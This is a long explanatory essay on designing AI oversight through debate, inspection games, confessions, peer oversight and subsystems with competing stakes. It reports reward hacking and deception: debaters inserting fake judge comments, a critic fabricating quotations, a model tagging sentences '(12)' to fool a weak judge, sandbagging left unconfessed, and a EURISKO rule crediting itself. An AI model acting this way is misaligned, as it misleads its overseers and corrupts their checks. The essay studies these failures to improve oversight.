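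Bob can provably beat a dishonest Alice on average with about as much computing effort as she uses. An honest Alice can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose an argument has 50 independent steps that must all be true. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 60% chance, but at 97% each, this drops to 22%. The rules reject such an argument even if it is correct, unless Alice can find a more stable one. The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

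Training may not find the honest strategies that a proof describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with about a billion weights each, to debate reading-comprehension questions under these rules. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or said nothing informative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training adjusts a model, not just the size of the models. But the training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so larger models and longer training might do better.

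### What trained debaters learn

Results with larger models are more encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model's judgement sets another's reward.) The model wrote a solution as Alice, then criticised it as Bob, within a word limit that ranged from 50 to 150 across experiments. A weaker Gemini model then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts were in Alice's favour, Alice got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

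Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She had learned to fool the judge, most often by adding comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These eventually appeared in nearly all her solutions. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through much more training. Rewarding her directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy near its peak probably matters more than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

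Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same under both and rarely conceded. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. With a much weaker judge, he made up quotations and wrote in capitals, and his valid criticisms were almost all about copying errors. In early tests without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length.

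Here, a reward that changed the model's weights had more influence than the role description, although role descriptions mattered more than payoffs stated in the prompt in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment. Training also overcame the role description when Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice's accuracy returned to about its usual peak because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

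*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a similar mix of results from one set of training runs with Qwen models. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to attack everything harshly. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the answer at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Two suggested fixes are a large penalty for false criticism and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

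A critic can also help without further training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on code and visual puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposed answer. For three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. These judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

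Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where the critic did not help, the judge did much less checking on its own when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals did not help in these tests, although Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from Alice helped in training when the judge was very weak.

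It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that selecting the best of many proposals against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. But in early tests by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. Retraining a proposer puts more pressure on a critic than choosing among the proposer's existing outputs, which might explain the difference.

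### A checker that earns a reward for each catch

Bob quibbled because, by the end of training, about three quarters of Alice's answers were right, so honest criticism could win him only about a quarter of the debates. A checker rewarded for finding faults does worse as faults become rarer.

Game theorists model this problem with the inspection game. Suppose a checker pays 1 to inspect and earns 10 if it catches an offence. An offender gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 8 if the checker catches it. The payoffs are:

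| | Offend | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Checker +9, offender −8 | Checker −1, offender 0 |
| Don't inspect | Checker 0, offender +2 | Checker 0, offender 0 |

If the offender always offended, the checker would always inspect, and offending would stop paying. If the offender then always complied, inspecting would stop paying too, and it could safely offend again. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, at rates that leave the other side with nothing to gain by changing:

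- If offences occur at rate *x*, inspecting earns the checker 10*x* − 1 on average, while not inspecting earns 0. These are equal when *x* is 10%.
- If inspections occur at rate *y*, offending earns the offender 2(1 − *y*) − 8*y*, or 2 − 10*y*, while complying earns 0. These are equal when *y* is 20%.

The checker therefore catches an offence in 2% of cases and misses one in another 8%. If offences fell below 10%, inspecting would reduce the checker's expected reward and it would stop. Its reward for inspecting thus depends on offences continuing. The checker might also do better by colluding with the offender.

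A harsher penalty doesn't reduce offences in this equilibrium. If the offender lost 18 instead of 8, the inspection rate would fall to 10%, offences would stay at 10%, and the checker would miss more of them. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. To halve the offence rate, a designer would have to double the reward for a catch or halve the cost of inspecting.

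Raising the reward can backfire if the checker commits to an inspection rate first and the offender responds to it. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more offences in such a game. Suppose the checker also loses 3 for every offence it misses. If it inspects just over 20% of the time, the offender never offends and the checker loses about 0.2 per case. If it inspects just under 20% of the time, the offender always offends. The checker then loses about 0.6 per case with a reward of 10 per catch, but gains about 1.4 with a reward of 20, so at the higher reward it would rather let the offences happen.

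Committing first doesn't always have this effect. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector with a limited number of visits who commits to a strategy keeps the other side acting legally for as long as visits remain. A designer could also fix the inspection rate at just above 20%, though that would take the decision away from the checker.

Subsystems that learn by trial and error may not settle at the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, offences and inspections rise and fall in cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually ends the cycle, and all the citizens end up behaving the same way, as do all the inspectors. High penalties then do work, because they make offending more likely to die out. Light penalties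 also do well, and medium ones do worst.

If inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the starting point. When offences start below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile (10% in the example above), everyone ends up offending. This is probably because the few inspectors all stop inspecting before offences reach that rate. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles between Alice and Bob but saw no clear ones.

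### False alarms and easy targets

The inspection game assumes that an inspection reveals the truth. In practice, a checker can report a fault that doesn't exist, and if a judge sometimes believes such reports, false reports can earn as much as true ones.

A designer can fine the checker for false alarms. If a correct report earns 10 and a false one costs *f*, then reporting a fault that has probability *p* of being real pays when

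10*p* > *f*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *f* / (10 + *f*)

With a fine of 10, the checker should report anything that is more likely than not to be a real fault, but with a fine of 90 it should report only when it is at least 90% sure, even though an 80% chance of a dangerous fault might be worth reporting. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* describes the same trade-off for police officers. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can reduce false arrests but allow more crime. Penalties that are too weak lead to careless investigations, which also weakens deterrence.

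A fine works only if somebody can tell which alarms are false. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a second checker for this. The first checker scored proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close it came to an expert's score, so it could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers trained the second checker to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the first checker's reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the second checker also produced these ratings, so some of the improvement could come from the first checker learning to get higher ratings without reporting flaws more accurately.

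Fines for false alarms don't stop a checker from concentrating on easy targets. Suppose looking for a typing error takes one unit of effort and succeeds 90% of the time, while looking for a subtle error in reasoning takes 20 units and succeeds 30% of the time. If the reward is 10 per catch, the checker earns an average of 9 per unit of effort from typing errors and 0.15 from subtle ones. The reward for a subtle error would have to be 600 to be equally attractive. A designer could set rewards by severity, but this requires knowing how serious each fault is, and the faults hardest to find may also be the hardest to rate.

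### Confessions

Another approach is to reward a model for reporting its own faults. The model often has better information about them than an outside checker, but normally loses reward by revealing them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After answering, the model is prompted for a confession, which lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

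*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the offence. The argument doesn't assume that the judge of the confession is hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should easily meet that threshold when the model can show exactly how it cheated.

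OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, 4.4% of all answers would be 22% of those cases. Most failures to confess seem to have come from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

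In another experiment, the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting broken instructions as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

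Later results were more mixed. Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to admit to bad behaviour on most of their tests, but apparently less likely on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. They also note that a model may answer honestly only about the problems a confession asks about.

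A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that honesty would stay easy to reward. A model that admits to cheating can point to the evidence, but a claim that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original answer. A model that could predict which lies would succeed might learn to confess only what a judge could find.

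Keeping the two rewards separate also matters. Shao and colleagues trained their proof-writing model to assess its own proofs too, but combined the rewards, with a weight of 0.76 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-assessment. The self-assessment was rewarded for matching the checker's score. When a proof failed, the model earned 0.24 for an honest self-assessment and nothing for claiming that the proof was perfect. But if the checker wrongly gave a flawed proof full marks, the model could earn 1 by claiming that it was perfect and only 0.76 by giving it a score of 0. OpenAI's method doesn't require a confession to agree with the grade for the answer.

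A confession doesn't prevent or correct anything unless somebody else acts on it. The confessing role has a stake in reporting accurately but no leverage over the answer, because the model has already given it.

### Peer oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A system of decisions has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for each harmful outcome.

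In their first example, three factories take turns dumping waste into lakes. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the first factory uses A and the second uses C, the third has to add to a lake that already has a load, so fish die. No factory ever had a strategy that guaranteed the fish would survive, so nobody is responsible. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always save the fish, which gives the system one-oversight.

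The second example has six factories and the same three lakes. Each lake has four factories on its shore, and its fish die only if all four use it. Three AI agents control two factories each: the first and fourth, the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. After the first three factories have dumped their waste, there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can end up with four.
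- One lake has two loads. Its fish will die only if both of the remaining factories on its shore use it. Different agents control those two factories, so either agent can save the fish.

At least two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die. Two agents would also be enough for two-oversight if one controlled the first three factories and the other the last three, because each could spread its own three loads evenly. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if any division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, some division among *k* agents does too. An efficient algorithm can find such a division or show that none exists.

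They say that *k* + 1-oversight protects against *k* rogue agents working together, because at least one other agent could have stopped any harm they caused. That agent still has to recognise its chance and use it. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may all miss the same danger, but the definition still counts them as separate agents.

The method also requires the agents to act in sequence. If three agents vote simultaneously and all choose a harmful option, none of them is responsible in this sense, because no single vote could have changed the result. The theory also leaves out the agents' rewards, so although it gives each agent power to affect the outcome, a designer would still have to give each one an incentive to prevent the harm.

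Finally, somebody has to list the harmful outcomes in advance. Dead fish clearly belong on the list, but agents with different values would disagree about a road that shortens thousands of commutes and shrinks a wetland.

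## Whether stakes granted by a designer can produce real disagreement about values

Two subsystems disagree about values if they rank outcomes differently and would still do so after sharing everything they know. A designer can arrange this easily, for instance by training one network on a reward for preserving wetland and another on a reward for shortening commutes. A sceptic can accept that these two will push for different roads and still think that the contest between them is staged. The argument has four premises:

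1. The designer sets each subsystem's interest.
2. The designer, or the training process, can change or remove that interest at any time.
3. The subsystems often share one set of weights, so they are really one model in several roles.
4. No subsystem can leave.

The sceptic concludes that the subsystems only act out a conflict that the designer has already settled.

Whether this follows depends on what makes a contest staged. Professional wrestlers and footballers both compete for money under rules somebody else wrote, and both can lose their contracts. Wrestling is staged because the promoter picks the winner beforehand, whereas a football league sets the rules but doesn't decide the result. By this standard, a premise supports the sceptic only if it implies that the designer can pick the winner of a particular dispute.

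### Who sets the interest

The first premise is true of most designs researchers have built, but also of many human jobs. A legislature sets a judge's salary and powers. A bank pays one employee to sell loans and another to turn down risky borrowers, and the two can sincerely disagree even though they have the same employer.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the judge and the loan officer, like Madison's officials, bring their own motives to the job. A subsystem starts with little except the default opinions it learned from its training text.

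In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler suggest that selection could make institutions follow motives that nobody in them had beforehand. They compare the profit motive of firms with the vote motive of politicians and the growth motive of government agencies. An agency with a growth motive does what elected leaders will pay for, but avoids doing it too cheaply in case they cut its budget. Profitable firms, vote-winning politicians and growing agencies come to dominate their fields, whatever the people in them feel. Miller and Drexler suggest that even if executives, politicians and bureaucrats were selfless and wanted only to keep the positions that let them do good, selection could still make their institutions follow the same three motives.

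Selection can therefore give a subsystem a motive, at least in how it behaves. But the motive depends on what selection rewards, which may have little to do with the subsystem's label. With one external funder, subsystems can disagree only about how to earn its money. Two funders who pay for different things can sustain a disagreement about ends without deciding in advance which side will win a given dispute.

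Designers influence the odds, as Humphrys did when he searched for reward sizes that made his robot behave as he wanted. A designer who keeps adjusting the sizes until the preferred side wins is close to staging the disagreement.

### Revocation

This makes the second premise the most serious one. Governments can take away offices too, but some constitutions restrict how they do it. The US Constitution lets Congress remove a federal judge by impeachment but forbids it to cut a sitting judge's pay, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome ruling. An AI developer usually has no such restriction, and may edit a subsystem's prompt or retrain it because it objected.

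Even occasional retraining can undo a stake. Suppose each time a subsystem blocks a plan, there is a 5% chance the developer gets annoyed and retrains it. A subsystem that blocks 50 plans has about an 8% chance of escaping retraining, while one that blocks five has a 77% chance. After a while, most of the subsystems still in place will rarely object, even if the developer never set out to remove dissent. This is the kind of selection Miller and Drexler describe, and it produces a motive to avoid annoying the developer.

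The sceptic is right about systems in which the developer revokes a stake in response to particular decisions, but a developer can avoid doing this. For example, the developer could fix the reward formulas for a year, or let somebody else approve any change to them. The developer would then lose some disputes, as a government does in its own courts, and would be slower to correct a subsystem that really had gone wrong.

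### One set of weights

Designers can choose whether subsystems share weights, and both Humphrys and Dulberg et al. trained theirs separately. Sharing weights also doesn't by itself make a contest staged. A chess program that trains against itself uses the same weights for White and Black, but it plays to win from both sides. In the debate training by Kenton et al., one Gemini model played both Alice and Bob, and Bob still learned to attack Alice's solutions.

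There are still reasons to prefer separate weights. If Alice and Bob share weights, the training that follows Bob's loss in a debate also changes Alice, and can make her better or worse at her own job.

Copies of a model also have the same default opinions. If the training text rarely mentions some value, none of the copies is likely to raise it, however large the reward for dissent. Their disagreement can then be real but cover too narrow a range of positions. Training models separately on the same text would only partly solve this.

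### Exit

Subsystems can't normally leave the system they belong to, but Miller and Drexler imagined a design in which they could. A computer system would contain many legal environments, each with its own rules, and programs could choose where to operate. New environments could start as altered copies of old ones. Environments that attracted many programs would spread, so selection would favour rules that suited the programs running under them. Miller and Drexler were unsure that this would produce good laws, and were willing to fall back on simple market rules.

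A subsystem that could leave would do better if no agreement were reached, so it would have a stronger bargaining position, as the veto holders do. If a verifier could sell its work to several systems, no single system could force it to agree by withholding payment.

A disagreement can be real even if one party can't leave. A conscript can't leave the army and a young child can't leave home, but both can disagree with the people in charge, even if they have less power to act on it. Being able to leave would strengthen an AI subsystem's bargaining position, but it would also require resources beyond the developer's control, which is a serious drawback.

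So only the second of the four premises gives the designer a way to pick the winner of a particular dispute, and the designer might not use it for that.

### Felt and functional stakes

A different objection would apply even if the designer could never change the stakes. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn". He thought that understanding what people say about guilt or self-respect requires caring about who you are and how your own life goes. On this view, a subsystem that argues for a wetland isn't disagreeing with anyone about the wetland's value, because nothing matters to the subsystem.

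Enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, trace caring to the fact that living things are precarious. A bacterium has to keep taking in sugar and repairing itself or it will fall apart, so sugar is good for the bacterium and not just something it swims towards. A program doesn't fall apart when it stops running. In Economy of Minds, a subsystem that can't pay its rent disappears only because Qi and colleagues wrote a rule that deletes it, and they could restore it from a backup.

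In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with something to lose. Each robot would have a soft, easily damaged body full of sensors, and would have to keep its internal conditions within the range it needs to keep working. Man and Damasio hoped this would give machines an equivalent of feelings. It would probably do little to produce disagreement inside a machine, because the subsystems of one robot would all depend on the same body and so have a reason to agree on keeping it intact.

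A stake is functional if it passes the four tests, so the outcome has a lasting effect on what the subsystem gets and does. It is also felt if losing is bad for the subsystem itself. Miller and Drexler relied only on functional stakes. They noted that participants in a computational market "are not hurt when they go broke", and listed this among the reasons not to copy human institutions too closely.

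Functional stakes seem to be enough for a system's decisions to reflect more than one set of values. A subsystem that loses reward for every hectare of wetland destroyed will learn to resist roads, whether or not it minds losing. But Haugeland's complaint points to a practical weakness. A subsystem that has learned only to protect hectares might not object if a wetland stayed the same size but lost all its birds, which a person who cares about the wetland would notice.

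If a subsystem did feel its gains and losses, its designer would face a new moral problem, because removing it through bankruptcy would no longer be harmless.

### A parliament of moral theories

If designers shouldn't choose which values win, they still have to decide how much power each set of values gets. Philosophers have studied a similar problem for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person has a credence in each theory, which is how probable they think it is that the theory is true.

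One proposal is a moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe it in detail. Each theory gets a number of imaginary delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. Their main example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner:

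| Theory | Kira's credence | Acceptable dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she has the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be acceptable, she has the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Neither method considers how much is at stake under each theory. For the human-welfare delegates, the curry means only a slightly less enjoyable meal, whereas other delegates think eating the pie or the clams would be seriously wrong.

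Newberry and Ord suggest that each option should win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A party with 51% of the delegates then can't ignore the rest, because it would lose 49% of the time if they all voted for something else. So both sides have a reason to look for an option everybody can accept. Newberry and Ord think Kira's delegates would probably agree on the curry, though the example doesn't include enough detail to prove it.

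Such a lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost every delegate opposes. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would see through this, but with imaginary delegates "we are free to stipulate their ignorance".

That contest is fully staged, since small parties bargain with power they don't have. This is harmless in a thought experiment. But if the delegates were capable language models, they might work out the real rule, and a majority that did would no longer have a reason to compromise.

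Majority preferences in a moral parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the outcome can depend on which pair comes up for a vote. Deciding everything at once would solve the problem but be too complicated to be practical. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

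### Credence as bargaining power

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a version of Nash's solution. With two theories, the person chooses the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Here *u* is an option's value according to a theory, *d* is the value of the default, and *p* is the person's credence in that theory. A higher credence makes a theory's gains count for more.

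In one of their examples, option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, option C is the reverse, option B is worth 0.7 to both, and the default is worth 0 to both. The formula selects B for any credence in the first theory between 30% and 70%. At 80%, it selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. Bargaining thus gives the less likely theory more influence than averaging the values by credence, which would score A at 0.8 and B at 0.7 and lead the person to choose A outright.

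A theory can't gain power by splitting into copies. If a theory with 40% credence becomes two identical ones with 20% each, their exponents add up to the same total. By contrast, Miller and Drexler expected that in a democracy with one vote per program, somebody would create vast numbers of useless programs just to vote.

The default is harder to settle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain "only metaphorically", so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The person could choose a lottery between the theories, the worst result for each, or doing nothing as the default. In an AI system, something would actually happen if the subsystems failed to agree, but the designer would have to choose what.

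Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* shows that this choice can shift power between theories. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The default is a lottery that gives all the money to one theory, with chances of 60% and 40%. If the health theory is risk-averse and values a share of the money at the square root of that share, it values a certain 36% as much as the lottery, because √0.36 = 0.6. The other theory is risk-neutral. The bargain then gives global health only about half the money, even though the donor still has 60% credence in the health theory.

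Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves tentatively prefer a version of averaging by credence to their bargaining approach.

### A trade between two theories

Lloyd instead models each theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The agents can spend their shares, trade them or make contracts. In the example above, 60% of the donations go to global health and 40% to future generations, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

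Dissenters can go bankrupt in an economy of subsystems, but not under this arrangement. In Lloyd's model, a theory with a 10% credence gets 10% of each new budget, even if everything it spends its share on is bad according to the other theories.

Trading lets each theory concentrate on the decisions that matter most to it. Lloyd gives an example with three goods, which could be wetlands, parks and buses. There are 100 units of money to spend this year, on wetlands or parks, and another 100 next year, on parks or buses. Two theories have a credence of 50% each, and they value each unit spent as follows:

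| | Wetlands | Parks | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the wetland theory | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to the bus theory | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Without a deal, each theory spends 50 units a year on whatever it ranks highest. This year the wetland theory buys wetlands and the bus theory buys parks. Next year the wetland theory buys parks and the bus theory buys buses. The total is 50 units of wetlands, 100 of parks and 50 of buses, which is worth 500 + 200 + 50 = 750 to each theory.

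The outcome is better under both theories if the bus theory's budget goes to wetlands this year and the wetland theory's budget goes to buses next year. Together they then buy 100 units of wetlands and 100 of buses, worth 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 under each theory.

The deal needs to be enforced. Next year, with the wetlands already bought, the wetland theory would do better by breaking its promise and buying parks. That would raise its total to 1,150 and lower the bus theory's to 700, less than the bus theory would have had without a deal. In Lloyd's model, contracts are binding by assumption. In an AI system, the arbiter would have to record what each subsystem had promised and enforce it.

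Lloyd also considers what happens if the person ignores the deal this year and doesn't buy the agreed wetlands. He argues that the wetland theory must still keep its side of the deal on the buses, because it received what it bargained for, the power to determine what the person should have done. That may be reasonable for a moral theory, but a subsystem whose reward depends on actual wetlands would have to keep its side of the deal and get nothing in return.

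### How values gain and lose ground

The starting shares don't determine the result of each decision, even if they never change. In the example, a theory with half the credence controlled all of this year's budget in exchange for giving up next year's. But fixed shares would still limit how much each theory could get overall, and a theory that started with no share would be unable to trade.

Lloyd therefore lets the shares follow the person's current credences, so that the "dead hand" of past credences doesn't govern the person. Suppose the bus theory makes its concession this year, and then the person moves most of their credence in it to a new theory. Next year, Lloyd's method recalculates all the bargains as if the person had always held the new credences. The new theory gets a share at once, and the bus theory loses some of its claim to the buses, even though it has already made its concession.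 This allows new values in but makes long-term deals less reliable.

Lloyd assumes that each agent is certain its own theory is true, so no other agent can change its mind. The agents may still agree to an inquiry that could ruin them. In another of Lloyd's examples, two agents can settle on a compromise worth 900 to each, while getting everything its own way would be worth 1,000 to either one. An infallible oracle offers to reveal which theory is true. Each agent is sure the oracle will pick its own theory, so each would give up as much as 100 in value for the answer, even though the agent whose theory is false would lose everything.

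A person's credences change in response to arguments and experience. An AI system would need a component to update its credences, and that component would have more power than any of the theories. If the developer sets the credences directly and changes them after unwelcome decisions, the sceptic's second premise applies again. A rule that users can inspect, or a body independent of the developer, would offer some protection against this. None of these philosophical proposals explains how to create such a rule or body, because they start from credences that a person already has.

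### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has a theory called coalitional agency that would undermine the sceptic's first premise. He argues that intelligent agents on every scale, including people, companies and countries, are best understood as coalitions of parts that compete and cooperate. A goal's biggest obstacle is often another goal, so goals that can learn will learn to handle competing goals. If so, a capable AI system might develop parts with conflicting interests by itself, and the designer's task would be to give those parts good ways to settle their conflicts.

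Ngo's best argument is about what is lost when separate agents merge into one. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each slice is as good as the last. They build a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their values. If Alice's weight is higher, she gets all the cake, and if Bob's is higher, he does. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same, so the smallest change could leave either of them with nothing.

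Two people sharing a cake would do better to agree that one will cut it and the other will choose, because then nobody has to know how much either of them likes cake, and neither can gain by exaggerating. Ngo suggests similar procedures for the parts of a mind, such as betting markets for factual predictions, auctions for choosing plans, and votes for values. He treats values separately because no later observation can show who was right about them.

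A coalition also has an advantage when its parts use different frameworks. One part may produce an ingenious plan, and another may be unable to find the flaw in it but have evidence that such plans usually fail. A system that forces both parts into one framework can easily lose the second part's warning.

Critics reply that the cake example depends on an unusual assumption. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, a weighted sum can divide the cake sensibly. If Alice and Bob each value their share at its square root, for example, and their values are weighted equally, each gets half. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about veto holders also suggests that the parts would gain by contracting until they acted as a single agent. Ngo thinks such results require more honesty, trust and foresight than real agents have.

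He describes the theory as tentative, and nobody has proved that bargaining parts would end up with the procedures he proposes. Even if they did, the resulting values might not include the ones people most want represented. For example, a system could develop an active coalition without having any part that gives weight to wetlands.

### Disagreement without stakes

Some AI systems already disagree internally, although none of their parts has anything to gain. Kim and colleagues used 8,262 problems to compare reasoning models with similar models that lack the extra reasoning training. They used another model to identify signs of conversation in the written reasoning. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B,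 another reasoning model, the differences were 46 and 38 points, and conflict between perspectives was 29 points more common.

In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." A second model identified seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One contained repeated suggestions for more colourful wordings, and another contained an objection that "deep-seated" added an idea that wasn't in the original. Such counts are approximate. When Kim and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of human debates, it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

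The conversational style appears to help the models reason. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Strengthening it raised accuracy on number puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then rewarded the models for correct answers. After 150 steps, a Llama model that had started with dialogues solved about 40% of the puzzles, compared with about 18% for one that had started with monologues.

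A developer may therefore not need to give a model's parts any stakes to get it to consider several approaches to a problem with a checkable answer. But all of this disagreement served a single reward. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model without any example dialogues, shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach the answer with fewer shifts.

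In a number puzzle, it makes sense for a model to drop alternative approaches once it has the answer, because they have no further use. But in a conflict about values, such as whether to build a road through a wetland, the wetland can still matter after the model has found a cheap route. Kim and colleagues didn't test such conflicts. If a model were rewarded only for finding cheap routes, though, a perspective in favor of protecting the wetland would probably fade as soon as the model could find them without it.

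## Collusion among subsystems

A stake gives a subsystem a reason to keep up an objection, but also to drop it if another subsystem makes that worthwhile. An early warning came from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed to discover new rules of thumb. Some of its rules dealt with a subject, such as mathematics or the design of fleets for a space-battle game. Others made new rules from old ones or judged how interesting a rule was. Rules with higher scores got more computing time.

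The journalist George Johnson writes that EURISKO rated the worth of its concepts on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. The concept "energy gun" started at 500 and fell to 100 once EURISKO had found how easily armour could stop one. Each concept also had what Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), calls a MyCreator slot. It held the name of the person who typed the concept in or the rule that produced it. At first every slot contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the names of rules.

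A rule counted as interesting if it had created interesting rules. According to *Comparative Ecology*, one rule reached the top score during a run just by listing itself as a creator of other rules that had scored well.

EURISKO found loopholes in the battle game in much the same way. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 people to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat welcomed this trick, which helped him win a tournament in 1981, but the same kind of search can also exploit loopholes in the program's own bookkeeping.

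Lenat controlled the problem largely by hand. About every 12 hours of machine time, he removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He also put some of the judging rules on a protected level that other rules couldn't change. Miller and Drexler point out in *Comparative Ecology* that this protection works only if everything that assigns scores is on the protected level, and then a large part of the system can no longer improve.

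### From self-reward to kickbacks

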